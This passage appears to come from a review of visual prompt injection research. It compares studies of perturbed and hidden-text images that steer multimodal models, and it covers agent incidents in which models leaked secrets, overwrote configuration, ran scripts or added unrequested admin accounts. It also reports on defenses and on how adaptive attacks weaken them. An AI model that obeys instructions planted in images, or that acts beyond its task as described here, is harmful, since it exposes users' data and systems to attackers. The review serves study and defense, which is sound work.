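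Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Image Hijacks*, first released in 2023. They used full access to the open model LLaVA to compute perturbed images that made it behave in a chosen way whatever the user asked. They tested the images with 1,000 requests they had not used to compute them.

The simplest image was designed to make the model answer every request with one fixed sentence, which invited the user to download a guide from an attacker's website. The model reproduced the sentence exactly in 94% to 100% of cases at the four largest of six perturbation sizes, but never at the two smallest. Another image was designed to make the model write a command that would email the user's request to the attacker. This worked in 73% to 96% of cases at the same four sizes, less often than the fixed sentence, presumably because the model also had to copy the user's words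 into the command. The assistant in this scenario was hypothetical, so no emails were sent.

Planting a false belief was harder. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that the Eiffel Tower now stood in Rome, the model answered all 20 test questions as if this were true. An image with no limit on its pixel changes had the same effect on 85% of the questions, but the best result was 40% within the limits used for the fixed sentence.

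None of these attacks transferred to other models. An image computed on LLaVA never produced the fixed sentence on BLIP-2, nor did one computed on BLIP-2 produce it on LLaVA. An image computed on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together worked in 99.8% of cases on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. Schaeffer and colleagues later found the same pattern with jailbreak images.

Bailey and colleagues knew that other researchers had already misled closed models with perturbed images. They pointed out that those images change the data a model receives, while their own images contain hidden instructions, so the methods that had transferred to closed models could not simply be extended to hijacks.

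### A written sentence that only the model sees

One possible way around this obstacle is to present the instruction visually. If a perturbation can make a model see a dog in a photograph of a panda, it might also make the model see a written sentence. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried this on four closed models in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*.

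Their images combine a perturbation with a very faint copy of the words. Without the faint copy, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54%, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the model reading that copy. The planted sentences were harmless. In one test, the user asked for a description of a photograph, and the planted sentence was something like a suggestion to search for a machine-learning conference's website. In the other, the user asked a science question about a picture, and the planted answer was "None of the above".

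| Closed model | Described the sentence (100 images) | Gave the sentence (100 images) | Gave the planted answer (100 questions) | Gave the sentence (1,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 74% | 82% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 53% | 58% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79% | 81% | 79% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 8% | 7% | 2% | not tested |

For the first column, the model's description had to resemble the one it gave of a plain picture of the sentence. For the others, its response had to resemble the sentence itself. Ding and colleagues say the second criterion requires the exact sentence, but they accepted any response that an AI judge scored above 0.3 for similarity.

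The average scores show how loose that is. Across all 1,000 images, including failures, the average was 0.315 for GPT-4o, 0.246 for GPT-5 and 0.308 for Gemini 2.5. Even if every failure scored zero, the successes would have averaged only 0.49, 0.45 and 0.42. If a verbatim copy scores close to 1, fewer than three in ten successes can have been verbatim. In the rest, the model either changed the sentence or surrounded it with other text, such as a description of the photograph.

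The results on the science questions were much clearer. The average scores almost equal the success rates (0.820 and 82% for GPT-4o, for example), so nearly every success was a full match. The researchers report no answers for unaltered pictures, but three weaker methods in the same test produced the planted answer in at most 3% of cases, so the models evidently did not tend to give that answer anyway.

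These success rates are substantial for closed models. Ding and colleagues call the alterations difficult to notice and show examples, but they report no test with viewers, so it is less certain that people would overlook them.

### Repeating a sentence and obeying it

When a user asks GPT-4o to describe a picture and it reports a sentence it sees there, it is doing what the user asked, just as a person describing a photograph of a street sign will often mention what the sign says. Repeating the sentence doesn't show that the sentence controls the model's behavior.

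Ding and colleagues don't distinguish between reading out a planted command and obeying it. They count an attack as successful if the model's output contains, implies or carries out the command. In the captioning test, an attack could therefore succeed if the model just read the command out. To obey a suggestion to search for a website, a model would have had to start a search, which the models in this test couldn't do.

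The science questions come closer to a real conflict, because the planted answer replaced the one the user wanted and could leave a student with a wrong answer. But the result resembles the false verdicts in earlier sections more than it resembles an obeyed command. The model may have read the planted words as part of the question material and chosen them as its answer.

The distinction is less sharp when the model controls an agent, because software then executes some of the model's output. If the model repeats a command in the right form and at the right moment, the command runs, regardless of why the model repeated it.

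Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, measured how often an attack makes a model write a planted command and how often that command takes effect. They put perturbed patches on web pages that computer-using agents visited while doing harmless tasks. In tests outside the live environment, the models produced the planted command in 84.5% of cases. In 600 live cases, the agent's software recognized the output as the attacker's intended action in 47.0%, and the command had its intended effect in 20.3%. The effects included copying a private key into an attacker's folder and deleting a directory of course notes, all on test machines. In some cases the agent ran the command and then returned to its original task, so a user who looked only at the finished work might not have noticed the attack.

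A success rate for the planted text alone would have overstated the number of real effects about fourfold. Even the 20.3% was measured under conditions that favored the attack. The agents all ran on openly available models, and Liu and colleagues computed each patch on the model it was meant to attack. The harmless tasks also required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands, so the planted command was less out of place than it would have been during a hotel booking.

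### Four requirements and a retest

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, asked whether such attacks would work on the closed models that companies currently sell. The team, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta, argued that earlier studies had made the problem easier in one way or another. They set four requirements for a practical attack:

1. The user gives the model a real, specific task, which the planted command has to compete with.
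2. The attacker controls only the image.
3. The attacker chooses a particular harmful outcome in advance, and the model has to produce it exactly.
4. The attack works on a closed model, without access to its weights or internal values.

The competing task consisted of 100 questions about scanned documents. In one scenario, the model's background instructions contained an invented person's private details, such as health conditions and financial events, with an instruction not to reveal them. The attack succeeded if the response contained the particular detail the attacker wanted. In the other scenario, the model had a tool it was supposed to use only if the user's request required it. The attack succeeded if the model called that tool with exactly the details the attacker had chosen. A description of the call, or a call with one wrong detail, counted as a failure. A fixed check decided each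 case, rather than a judge's similarity score.

The researchers retested the method of Ding and colleagues and two other perturbation methods. They also tested two attacks that use readable text. The first puts written instructions in the image, in the style of an earlier benchmark. The second is their own, and they refine its text through repeated queries to the model. The table gives the success rates on the three closed models, out of 100 tasks each.

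| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7: data | GPT-5.5: data | Gemini 3.1 Pro: data | Claude Opus 4.7: tool | GPT-5.5: tool | Gemini 3.1 Pro: tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted-sentence perturbation | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Two other perturbation methods | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plainly written instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Refined readable text | 90% | 99% | 99% | 47% | 47% | 85% |

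A result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so perturbations could still work occasionally, but not at anything close to the rates that Ding and colleagues reported.

One of the two other methods was the team's own attempt to make perturbations more likely to succeed. It used more capable open models as surrogates, larger images, and changes that could be as visible as needed. The team designed the images to produce an exact output directly, as in the 2023 hijacks. The method still failed in every case, including on three open models that were not among its surrogates. Neither image size nor the need for concealment can explain this failure, which one would expect from the research on jailbreak transfer.

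The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a current commercial model. In ten of 100 tasks, an image with a hidden instruction led it to make exactly the tool call an attacker had chosen, while its user was asking about something else. This is the best evidence here that a perturbation can make a closed model act on a planted command. But Gemini turned out to be unusually good at reading faint text, so it may have read the faint copy of the words directly, with little help from the perturbation.

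### How both sets of figures can be right

The two papers report success rates of 54% to 73% and 0% to 10% for the same method. Both could be right, because they tested the models for different things.

A planted sentence can fit into the answer when a user asks for a description of a picture, since describing it includes reading its text, but not when the user asks about a figure in a scanned form. The planted content in the retest was also longer and had to be reproduced more exactly. A conference suggestion can lose a word and still score above 0.3, but a tool call fails if one argument is misspelled. To leak a private detail, the model has to do more than read the image, because the detail is in its instructions.

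The studies also used different models and images. Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, while Chen and colleagues tested later models from the same three companies. The planted-sentence method produces images of a fixed, low resolution, which might matter more for the scanned documents used in the retest than for photographs.

These conditions all changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The team that ran the retest also has a competing attack, and it doesn't report first repeating the original captioning test to confirm that its copy of the method worked. The ten successes on Gemini suggest that the copy worked to some extent.

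Chen and colleagues' explanation for the failures is the number of possible outputs. A classifier that sorts pictures into *K* categories has only *K* possible answers, while a model that writes *L* word fragments from a vocabulary of *N* has *N*^*L*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, there are 10^100 possible texts of 20 fragments, so steering a model to one of them should be far harder than changing a label. But the refined readable text got exact tool calls out of the same models, which have the same range of outputs. The range must therefore be an obstacle mainly for perturbations, which have to convey every character to a model whose encoder the attacker has never seen.

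The row for plainly written instructions shows a second obstacle. Closed models could easily read these instructions but usually did not follow them. The instructions never extracted private data from a closed model, and they produced the right tool call in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini. By the upper limit on misperception attacks, even a perfect perturbation that made a model see those same instructions could not be expected to do better.

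So the models often read a command in an image without following it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training. Models learn to follow instructions mostly from typed text, and they may treat words in a picture as content to report on. The captioning test could not reveal this partial barrier between images and typed text, because a model would mention the sentence whether or not it would follow it.

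### What readable text achieved

The refined text got through that barrier much more often. All three closed models revealed the private detail in at least 90% of tasks, although their instructions forbade it. Tool calls succeeded less often, in 47% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably because every part of a tool call has to be correct, while a response can leak a detail in any wording.

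Most of the success on the two more resistant models came from repeated queries. With a single, unrefined attempt, the success rate for tool calls was 4% on Claude, 6% on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini. The first two rates are barely distinguishable from the 0% of the perturbation methods. The table therefore partly compares an attacker who can query the target up to 1,600 times per image with one who never queries it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the queries are expensive, and a company might notice that many similar requests from one account.

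The text was also easy to see, so these success rates are not for hidden commands. The attack adds a line of writing to the document, which a user who opened the image would find. This matters less when an agent processes the images, because a person may never look at them.

The researchers tested what happens as the text fades into the page. On Claude and GPT-5.5, the success rate for tool calls dropped steadily from 47% to zero at the lowest contrast. On Gemini, it fell only from 85% to 77%. They report no test of how faint the text must be before people miss it, so the figures don't show whether Gemini can read a command too faint for people to notice. The results do suggest that hiding the text makes the attack much less successful on the other two models.

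Two further tests concern an attacker who knows less. In the first, the researchers took images refined on Claude Opus 4.7 and tried them on the other two models. The paper's text and table report the results differently. According to the text, 43% of the injections that worked on Claude also worked on GPT-5.5, and 46% also worked on Gemini. The table gives success rates of 20% for GPT-5.5 and 39% for Gemini, and presents the 43% and 46% as the share of each model's own original rate that remained. The two accounts agree for GPT-5.5 because it had the same original rate as Claude, 47%. They conflict for Gemini, since 46% of Claude's 47 successes would be about 22 images, not 39. On either reading, readable text transferred between closed models considerably better than any of the perturbations did.

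In the second test, the attacker didn't know the user's question. The researchers refined the text using one document and question, then tested it on a different document with a different question. It worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. An attacker who posts a picture online for strangers to use wouldn't know their questions either, so these rates are a better guide to that situation than 47% and 85%.

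All these tests presented the image as part of the user's message. An agent that browses the web may instead receive images as tool output, which models learn to trust less than user messages. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to be weaker in that setting but did not test it.

### An agent in a public chat channel

To see whether the attack could cause lasting damage, the researchers tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and can answer messages on chat platforms. In their scenario, the owner has connected the agent to a public Discord channel, where a stranger sends it a message and an image.

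OpenClaw has standing instructions not to follow commands in outside material, and it wraps messages from strangers in warnings. The attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of the configuration files it loads every time it starts. A sentence added to such a file can allow the agent to do something it would otherwise refuse, and the agent will read it as coming from its owner. The attack succeeded only if the agent made exactly the right change and posted nothing else in the channel that might alert someone.

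In a simulated version of the agent, with 100 such changes as goals, text messages alone succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on GPT-5.5, even after long refinement. Combining a message with an image succeeded in 100% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% on GPT-5.5. The researchers then sent one of the resulting images and a message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent changed its configuration and, after a follow-up message, downloaded and ran a script.

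Of the closed-model experiments in this section, this one comes closest to actual harm, because an intruder who can run a script on someone's computer can do almost anything there. But it relaxes two of the team's own requirements. The attacker was the one talking to the agent, so there was no user with a competing task. And the attacker controlled text as well as the image, including text meant to convince the agent that what followed came from its owner. The researchers report no result for the image alone. They showed that a picture containing readable words, rather than a perturbation, can carry a text attack past defenses that stop the text by itself.

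### Defenses against the readable text

Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defenses on the images from the tool-call scenario. Two are warnings in the model's instructions, and two degrade the image before it reaches the model. The other three use a second model to extract the document's text and pass it along with the image. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
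|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Lowering the resolution and restoring it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text, with suspected commands removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
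| Extracted text, complete but marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defense brought the rate close to zero on all three models, and the best defense for one model could be nearly useless for another. Warnings had little effect on GPT-5.5, but blurring the image almost stopped the attack. On Gemini, warnings worked well and blurring was much less effective. This fits the test with fading text, where GPT-5.5 could no longer read the command as the contrast dropped, but Gemini still could. GPT-5.5 seems to follow such commands whenever it can read them, while Gemini can read them under almost any conditions but will disregard them if told to. Both defenses worked on Claude Opus 4.7, warnings more so than blurring.

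The complete extracted text, marked as untrusted, was the most consistent defense. It worked better on all three models than text from which the second model had removed suspected commands, even though it still contained the attacker's words. The researchers don't explain why, but marking the text may matter more than removing suspected commands, because the command remained visible in the image either way.

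The defenses are probably weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers acknowledge that they refined the images against undefended models and did not let the attack adapt to each defense, as a determined attacker would. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an idea of how much adaptation can help an attacker. It describes web pages adapted to particular defenses on one open model. When the successful pages were tried on two other models behind the same defenses, they still compromised the agent more than 80% of the time in each of the 42 combinations. That test covered only open models and started from pages that had already worked once.

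The side effects of the defenses are also unknown. Chen and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded but not how well the models still answered users' questions, and blurring a scan makes it harder for everyone to read.

### Other claims of "black-box" success

Several more papers from 2026 report hidden commands that work on models the attacker could not inspect, or on agents people might use, but few of these papers involve a closed model.

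Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, come closest to meeting the four requirements. Their perturbed images have to override a real question. For instance, a user asks whether any cutlery is visible, and the model answers as though asked which animal is in the picture. They report an average success rate of 66.36% in what they call a black-box setting, meaning that they computed the image on one open model and tested it on another. All six target models were open, and most were of an older generation.

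Their success rates also depend heavily on how closely the surrogate model is related to the target. With an image computed on its direct predecessor, the attack on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six models, succeeded in 12.75% to 29.41% of cases, depending on the set of pictures. With the three older models as surrogates, the rate on one set of pictures was about 10%. The attacker in this study also has to know the user's question in advance. The attack goes further than making a model repeat a sentence, because it changes what the model does, but the results give little reason to expect the same effect on a closed model of unknown design.

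In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider an advertiser who controls only one slot on an otherwise trustworthy web page and wants a shopping agent to click on something. This limit on what the attacker can control is realistic, but the assumption that the attacker has full access to the agent's model is less so. Dai and colleagues justify it by noting that many people run agents on open models to save money. The results are therefore relevant to those people but don't cover closed assistants.

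In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with an attack hidden in the text prompt rather than the image. A user copies a string of text into a prompt, perhaps from a website that shares prompt templates, and the same string works across many pictures.

The 2026 papers that did succeed against closed models used text placed in the image for the model to read. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, placed barely visible instructions in photographs and got GPT-4 Turbo to follow them in up to 64% of cases, though Chen and colleagues note that no user task competed with the instructions. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) exploits a file format that stores two versions of a picture. In every task-manipulation test, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 acted on the version its user did not see. The same paper includes one image with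 a computed perturbation, which made Qwen3.8-27B, a model the researchers had full access to, produce a planted sentence.

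## Text that people overlook and models read

When attacks that used readable text in images succeeded against closed models in controlled tests, the models had read the text correctly. Only a user who hadn't noticed the text might have misunderstood the picture.

A model that reads text a person overlooked is right about the picture, unlike a model with an induced misperception. The person would agree after enlarging the picture, raising the contrast or just opening the file.

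Perturbations and hidden text can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose an assistant examines a scan with a visible tumor and reports healthy tissue. A perturbation may have made the tumor look like healthy tissue to the model, or the model may have followed an instruction in faint print to call it healthy. Either way, the scan looks unaltered to the user.

The difference affects how hard the attack is and what might stop it. An attacker needs a surrogate model to craft a perturbation but not to hide text, because all current multimodal models can read. Better vision might protect a model against perturbations, but it would also help the model read fainter text. If a service showed users exactly what the model receives, they might spot hidden words, but a perturbed image would still look normal to them.

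The same gap between what people and models read also exists in text without images. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes how it arises on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. People read formatted pages, which can hide some of the text, while most AI agents receive the full unformatted source.

### Cancers reported as healthy organs

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden instructions on medical images. The images came from 18 patients, each with a confirmed cancer that looked highly suspicious. There were three patients for each of six kinds of image: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images of the digestive tract, and microscope images of tissue.

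The researchers asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template with a line for abnormalities. In the attacks, they added an instruction to report the organ as healthy. A doctor then judged whether each answer had missed the cancer. The researchers tested four commercial models and excluded a fifth, Gemini 1.5, because its safeguards kept it from working on radiology images.

| Model | Cancer missed without the instruction | Cancer missed with the instruction |
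|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column is based on 54 answers per model, three for each patient. Even if each patient counted only once, the 95% range for GPT-4o would be 9% to 45% without the instruction and 67% to 97% with it, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The second column combines results from three kinds of attack, so it isn't the success rate of hidden text alone. In the first, the researchers typed the instruction openly into the request. In the second, they put it in the medical image, and in the third, in a picture sent just before the medical image. The third was less effective overall.

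Faint or tiny words affected GPT-4o and Reka Core about as much as large, clear ones. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69% with clear words to 14% with faint ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 58% to 33%. Claude 3 Opus missed more than 14% of cancers even with no instruction, so it probably couldn't read the faint words. Clusmann and colleagues write that the less visible instructions are not obvious to human observers, but they report no test with observers.

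In this study the model reads an instruction correctly, follows it, and gives a false account of the picture, whereas the false verdicts on historical photographs began with a misreading. The model may well have recognized the cancer. Some answers reported no abnormalities but added that the model had ignored them as instructed. The researchers counted those answers as harmless, and a doctor who read one would know that something was wrong.

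One of the tested defenses also suggests that the models could often detect what they reported as absent. Adding a reminder about ethical standards to the request lowered the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Such a reminder should do little for a model that can't detect the cancer, but it could help one that detects it and has been instructed not to report it. Neither the reminder nor a second copy of the model instructed to look for malicious content protected the other three models.

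An attacker would need to alter the image before it reached the model, for instance at an outside imaging provider or through a malicious browser extension. The study was a simulation using models from 2024. Even without an attack, those models missed 17% to 41% of conspicuous cancers, so hospitals already had good reason not to rely on them alone.

### False captions in surgical video

Some of the same researchers later ran a similar test on video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 clips of operations, with eight tasks such as detecting bleeding, finding polyps or spotting a surgical sponge. They compared the models' accuracy on the original clips with accuracy when misleading words appeared on screen throughout the video or in the typed request.

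| Model | No attack | Words on the video | Words in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 50% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 24% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL (open) | 70% | 16% | 21% |

Most of these words were easy to see. To test whether an attack needs conspicuous text, the researchers added two subtler versions to ten clips that showed bleeding. On the original clips, both Gemini models detected the bleeding every time. A conspicuous caption denying it lowered their accuracy to 57% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 77% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), while the subtler versions lowered it only to between 83% and 93%. On o4-mini-high, one subtler version lowered accuracy from 80% to 50%, as much as the conspicuous caption did. As in the cancer study, the researchers did not test whether people would overlook the words.

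The caption in the bleeding test made a false statement and gave no instruction. A model might therefore have accepted it as true, as a person might believe a label on a medical monitor. This is a third way to reach the same wrong answer, besides misperceiving the image and obeying an instruction.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues think the false captions interfere with how the models perceive the video, not just with their final verdict. They asked the models to assess the blood's color, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. With the false caption, the models made more mistakes in these steps too. For o4-mini-high, accuracy on the flow of blood fell from 73% to 37%, the same as for its final verdict.

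That would blur the line between overlooked text and induced misperception, but there is another possible explanation. The model also writes the intermediate steps as text, so if it already accepts the caption, it may describe the blood to match. The models judged color more reliably than flow or quantity, which suggests that they had not simply stopped seeing blood. In some answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro even warned that words on the video did not match the footage.

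In either case, the words were on the video and the model read them, but it mistakenly gave them more weight than the operation shown.

### Words that appear when a service shrinks a picture

In the medical tests, a person looking closely at the same image could have found the words. In another kind of attack, the user's version of the picture contains no readable words. AI services often shrink large pictures before passing them to a model. Shrinking merges many pixels into fewer, which lets an attacker design the original so that words appear in the smaller version.

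The security company Trail of Bits disclosed attacks of this kind on commercial products in August 2025. According to Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), they worked on:

- Gemini's website and its programming interface
- Gemini CLI, Google's tool for using the model from a command line
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
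- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

The most serious result came from Gemini CLI. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets software act in a person's other accounts. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, and the model followed the words that appeared when the picture was shrunk. It emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

The email went through without confirmation because the Zapier connection was set to approve every action automatically, which the researchers describe as its default configuration. A confirmation prompt would have given the user a chance to notice that nobody had requested it.

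For the other products, Trail of Bits reports that the attack worked but describes no comparable loss of data. It gives no success rates for any of them, so the disclosure shows that the attack was possible on these products in 2025 but not how reliable it was. Products also shrink pictures in different ways, so a single picture wouldn't work on all of them, and the researchers had to match their images to each one.

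In this attack too, the model read the picture correctly. A person who looked at the shrunken picture would have read the same words. But Gemini CLI showed no preview, and Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one. SecurityWeek points out that a victim who never sees the rescaled image is even less likely to discover the attack. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* describes an attack that exploited a similar mismatch, in which an agent acted on a second version of a picture stored in the same file.

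Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or showing users the version the model receives. It reports no reply from Google or Genspark. As a security company, it has a commercial interest in security problems, but it names the products and explains what the calendar theft depended on, which makes its account easier to assess than most.

Browsers that act for their users have raised the same concern. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* discusses a report by Brave, which makes a competing browser, on vulnerabilities in Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers. Brave warned that an attacker might steal money or private data from someone who is signed in to a bank or email account. The warning describes a possible theft rather than an actual one.

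### An unrequested administrator account

In July 2026 DeepKeep, which sells security for AI systems, announced an attack it called InkJect. Here the picture sits in a public repository of code and other files, and an AI agent comes across it while working for someone else.

*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports a test in which a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access to the site's back end. The developer received no indication that the model had done more than it was asked. In another article for SecurityLab, Antipov describes a version in which the user asks the agent to set up a website from a public repository. The site works normally, but the agent has also created an administrator account with login details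 chosen by the attacker.

DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. Antipov, drawing on the company's own post, reports that all four followed the hidden instructions in both forms DeepKeep tried. Davison reports that success rates varied across the models. Both can be true if every model followed the instructions at least once and some did so more often than others, but neither writer gives success rates or the number of attempts.

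The agent's permissions are also unclear. To do what DeepKeep describes, it must have been able to change the site's code and create accounts, apparently without a person approving each step. Someone reviewing such changes before they took effect might have rejected the extra login system.

DeepKeep's chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, told the press that the finding should be a "serious wake-up call" and that AI systems need purpose-built security. DeepKeep sells such security, so it benefits if businesses believe their existing defenses don't work. The test is still worth taking seriously because DeepKeep named the models and informed OpenAI and Anthropic. But without success rates, InkJect is best treated as a demonstration that the attack can work.

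### A picture that nobody opened

On July 11, nine days after the InkJect announcement, two academics published a similar attack on coding assistants. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* attributes it to Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City. Their report is titled *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it*, and they call the attack Ghostcommit.

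The attacker proposes a change to a software project and includes a picture with instructions written in it. Nothing happens when the project accepts the change. Later, a developer asks a coding agent for an unrelated feature. The agent reads the picture and copies the project's passwords and access keys into the new code in a disguised form. If the code is public, the attacker can recover them.

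These words went unnoticed and the change passed because human reviewers tend to read the code and skip attached images, and the automated reviewers in the test did the same. When the researchers put a similar instruction in plain text, two AI reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged it as a serious problem, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*.

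The researchers examined 6,480 proposed changes in 300 of the most active public projects over 90 days and found that 73% of those accepted had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. This makes it more plausible that a malicious picture could enter a project, though the figure doesn't show how many projects would accept one from a stranger.

The researchers tried eleven combinations of coding tool and model. Cyber Security News names these outcomes:

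| Coding tool | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2, GPT-5.5 | Leaked the secrets |
| Antigravity | Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Leaked the secrets |
| Antigravity | Claude Opus | Wrote the secrets into the code, then deleted them |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 | Refused |

Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in two tools. In the third, Claude Code, it read the same project rules but refused, replying that it would be inappropriate to pass on the secrets. Its ability to read was the same in all three tools, so the difference must come from the instructions or permissions the tools gave it. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the tool around a model determines which files to load, which project rules to trust and what safeguards to apply.

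The researchers conclude that the tool influenced the outcome more than the model did. The results for Sonnet support this, but Sonnet is the only model named for all three tools, and the models named for Claude Code are all from Anthropic. The model evidently mattered too, since in Antigravity, Opus detected the trick and deleted the secrets, while Sonnet and two Gemini models leaked them.

All the agents that leaked secrets could open the file containing them and write to the project's code. Malwarebytes therefore recommends restricting agents' access to secrets and inspecting non-text attachments. Without access to the file, an agent can't leak its contents, regardless of what it reads in an image.

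Unlike DeepKeep, Chattopadhyay and Ediga had no security product to promote, although several companies that reported on their work have one. They also built a prototype reviewer that examines pictures as well as text. On 80 proposed changes it had not seen before, it caught 49 of 50 attacks and flagged none of the 30 harmless changes. A small open model was enough because the reviewer only had to read what was in the picture. These are the developers' own results, and an attacker who knew about the reviewer might find ways around it.

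Both July disclosures seem to conflict with the controlled tests, in which closed models usually ignored instructions plainly written in an image. DeepKeep reports that its four models would have refused the same instructions if they had appeared as ordinary text. The most likely explanation is that the text in these images appeared to be part of the task. An agent that builds a website from a repository normally uses the repository's files to determine what to build, and a coding agent is supposed to follow a project's conventions. In the controlled tests, by contrast, the command was unrelated to the user's question.

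The Ghostcommit attack also used a text file that directed the agent to the picture, so it doesn't meet the controlled tests' requirement that the attacker control only the image. This advantage is realistic in a software project, because anyone who can propose adding a picture can usually propose adding a text file too.

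## What interrupts the chain

Keeping passwords out of an agent's reach limits the damage whether it misreads an image or follows words hidden in one. The chain from a computed perturbation to harm can break at three points. The model may still interpret the image correctly, it may misread the image without doing anything harmful, or nobody may rely on what it does.

### Where the attacks failed

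Printed text was the biggest obstacle to Zhang and colleagues' attack. In their tests with news screenshots, the attack failed on every model if the article's text was unaltered. Even when it worked, asking what the article said led the model to read the headline, find the full article on the web and name the right person. Users can therefore protect themselves by asking about the words on a package or in a headline. But clear text doesn't reliably prevent errors, since most models misnamed the subject of the actor's obituary even though his name was printed.

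According to Zhang and colleagues, the alterations also tend to leave faint shapes that are visible in high-resolution pictures, which may be part of the reason they work on so many models. Fainter alterations work less often. At half the usual strength, attempts to make a model name a chosen celebrity almost never succeeded. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy halved the strength they normally used, their success rate fell from 97% to 82% on GPT-5, from 85% to 46% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 70% to 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

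To mislead all these models, an attacker may therefore have to use marks that some people could see. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack can still succeed even if only some people overlook them.

### Cleaning the image

A service can try to destroy any perturbation by processing every uploaded image before the model receives it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested eight ways of doing this on 50 altered images. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

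| Processing step | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing, two sizes | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Added noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter (a kind of smoothing) | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighboring pixels | 62% | 56% |

With so few images, compression and resizing made no clear difference. Noise and smoothing helped, but more than half of the attacks still worked. An attack counted as working if the model described the target, judged by the lenient similarity threshold of 0.3. When an attack failed, the model may still have misread the original picture in some other way. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't report how well the models described unaltered pictures after the same processing.

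Nobody had designed the altered images in this test to survive cleaning. An attacker who knows that a service smooths its images can look for a perturbation that smoothing doesn't remove.

### Why it matters whether the attacker adapts

An adaptive attack targets the defense along with the model. Many tests don't include one, so they show only how well a defense works against attackers who don't know about it. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) states that its altered images were computed on the undefended model, on the assumption that attackers don't know about the defense. *VALD* (2026) tests a detector for multimodal models against published attacks in their standard set-ups. Stronger attacks can also defeat a defense without adapting to it. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing defenses of its type get much worse as attacks get stronger.

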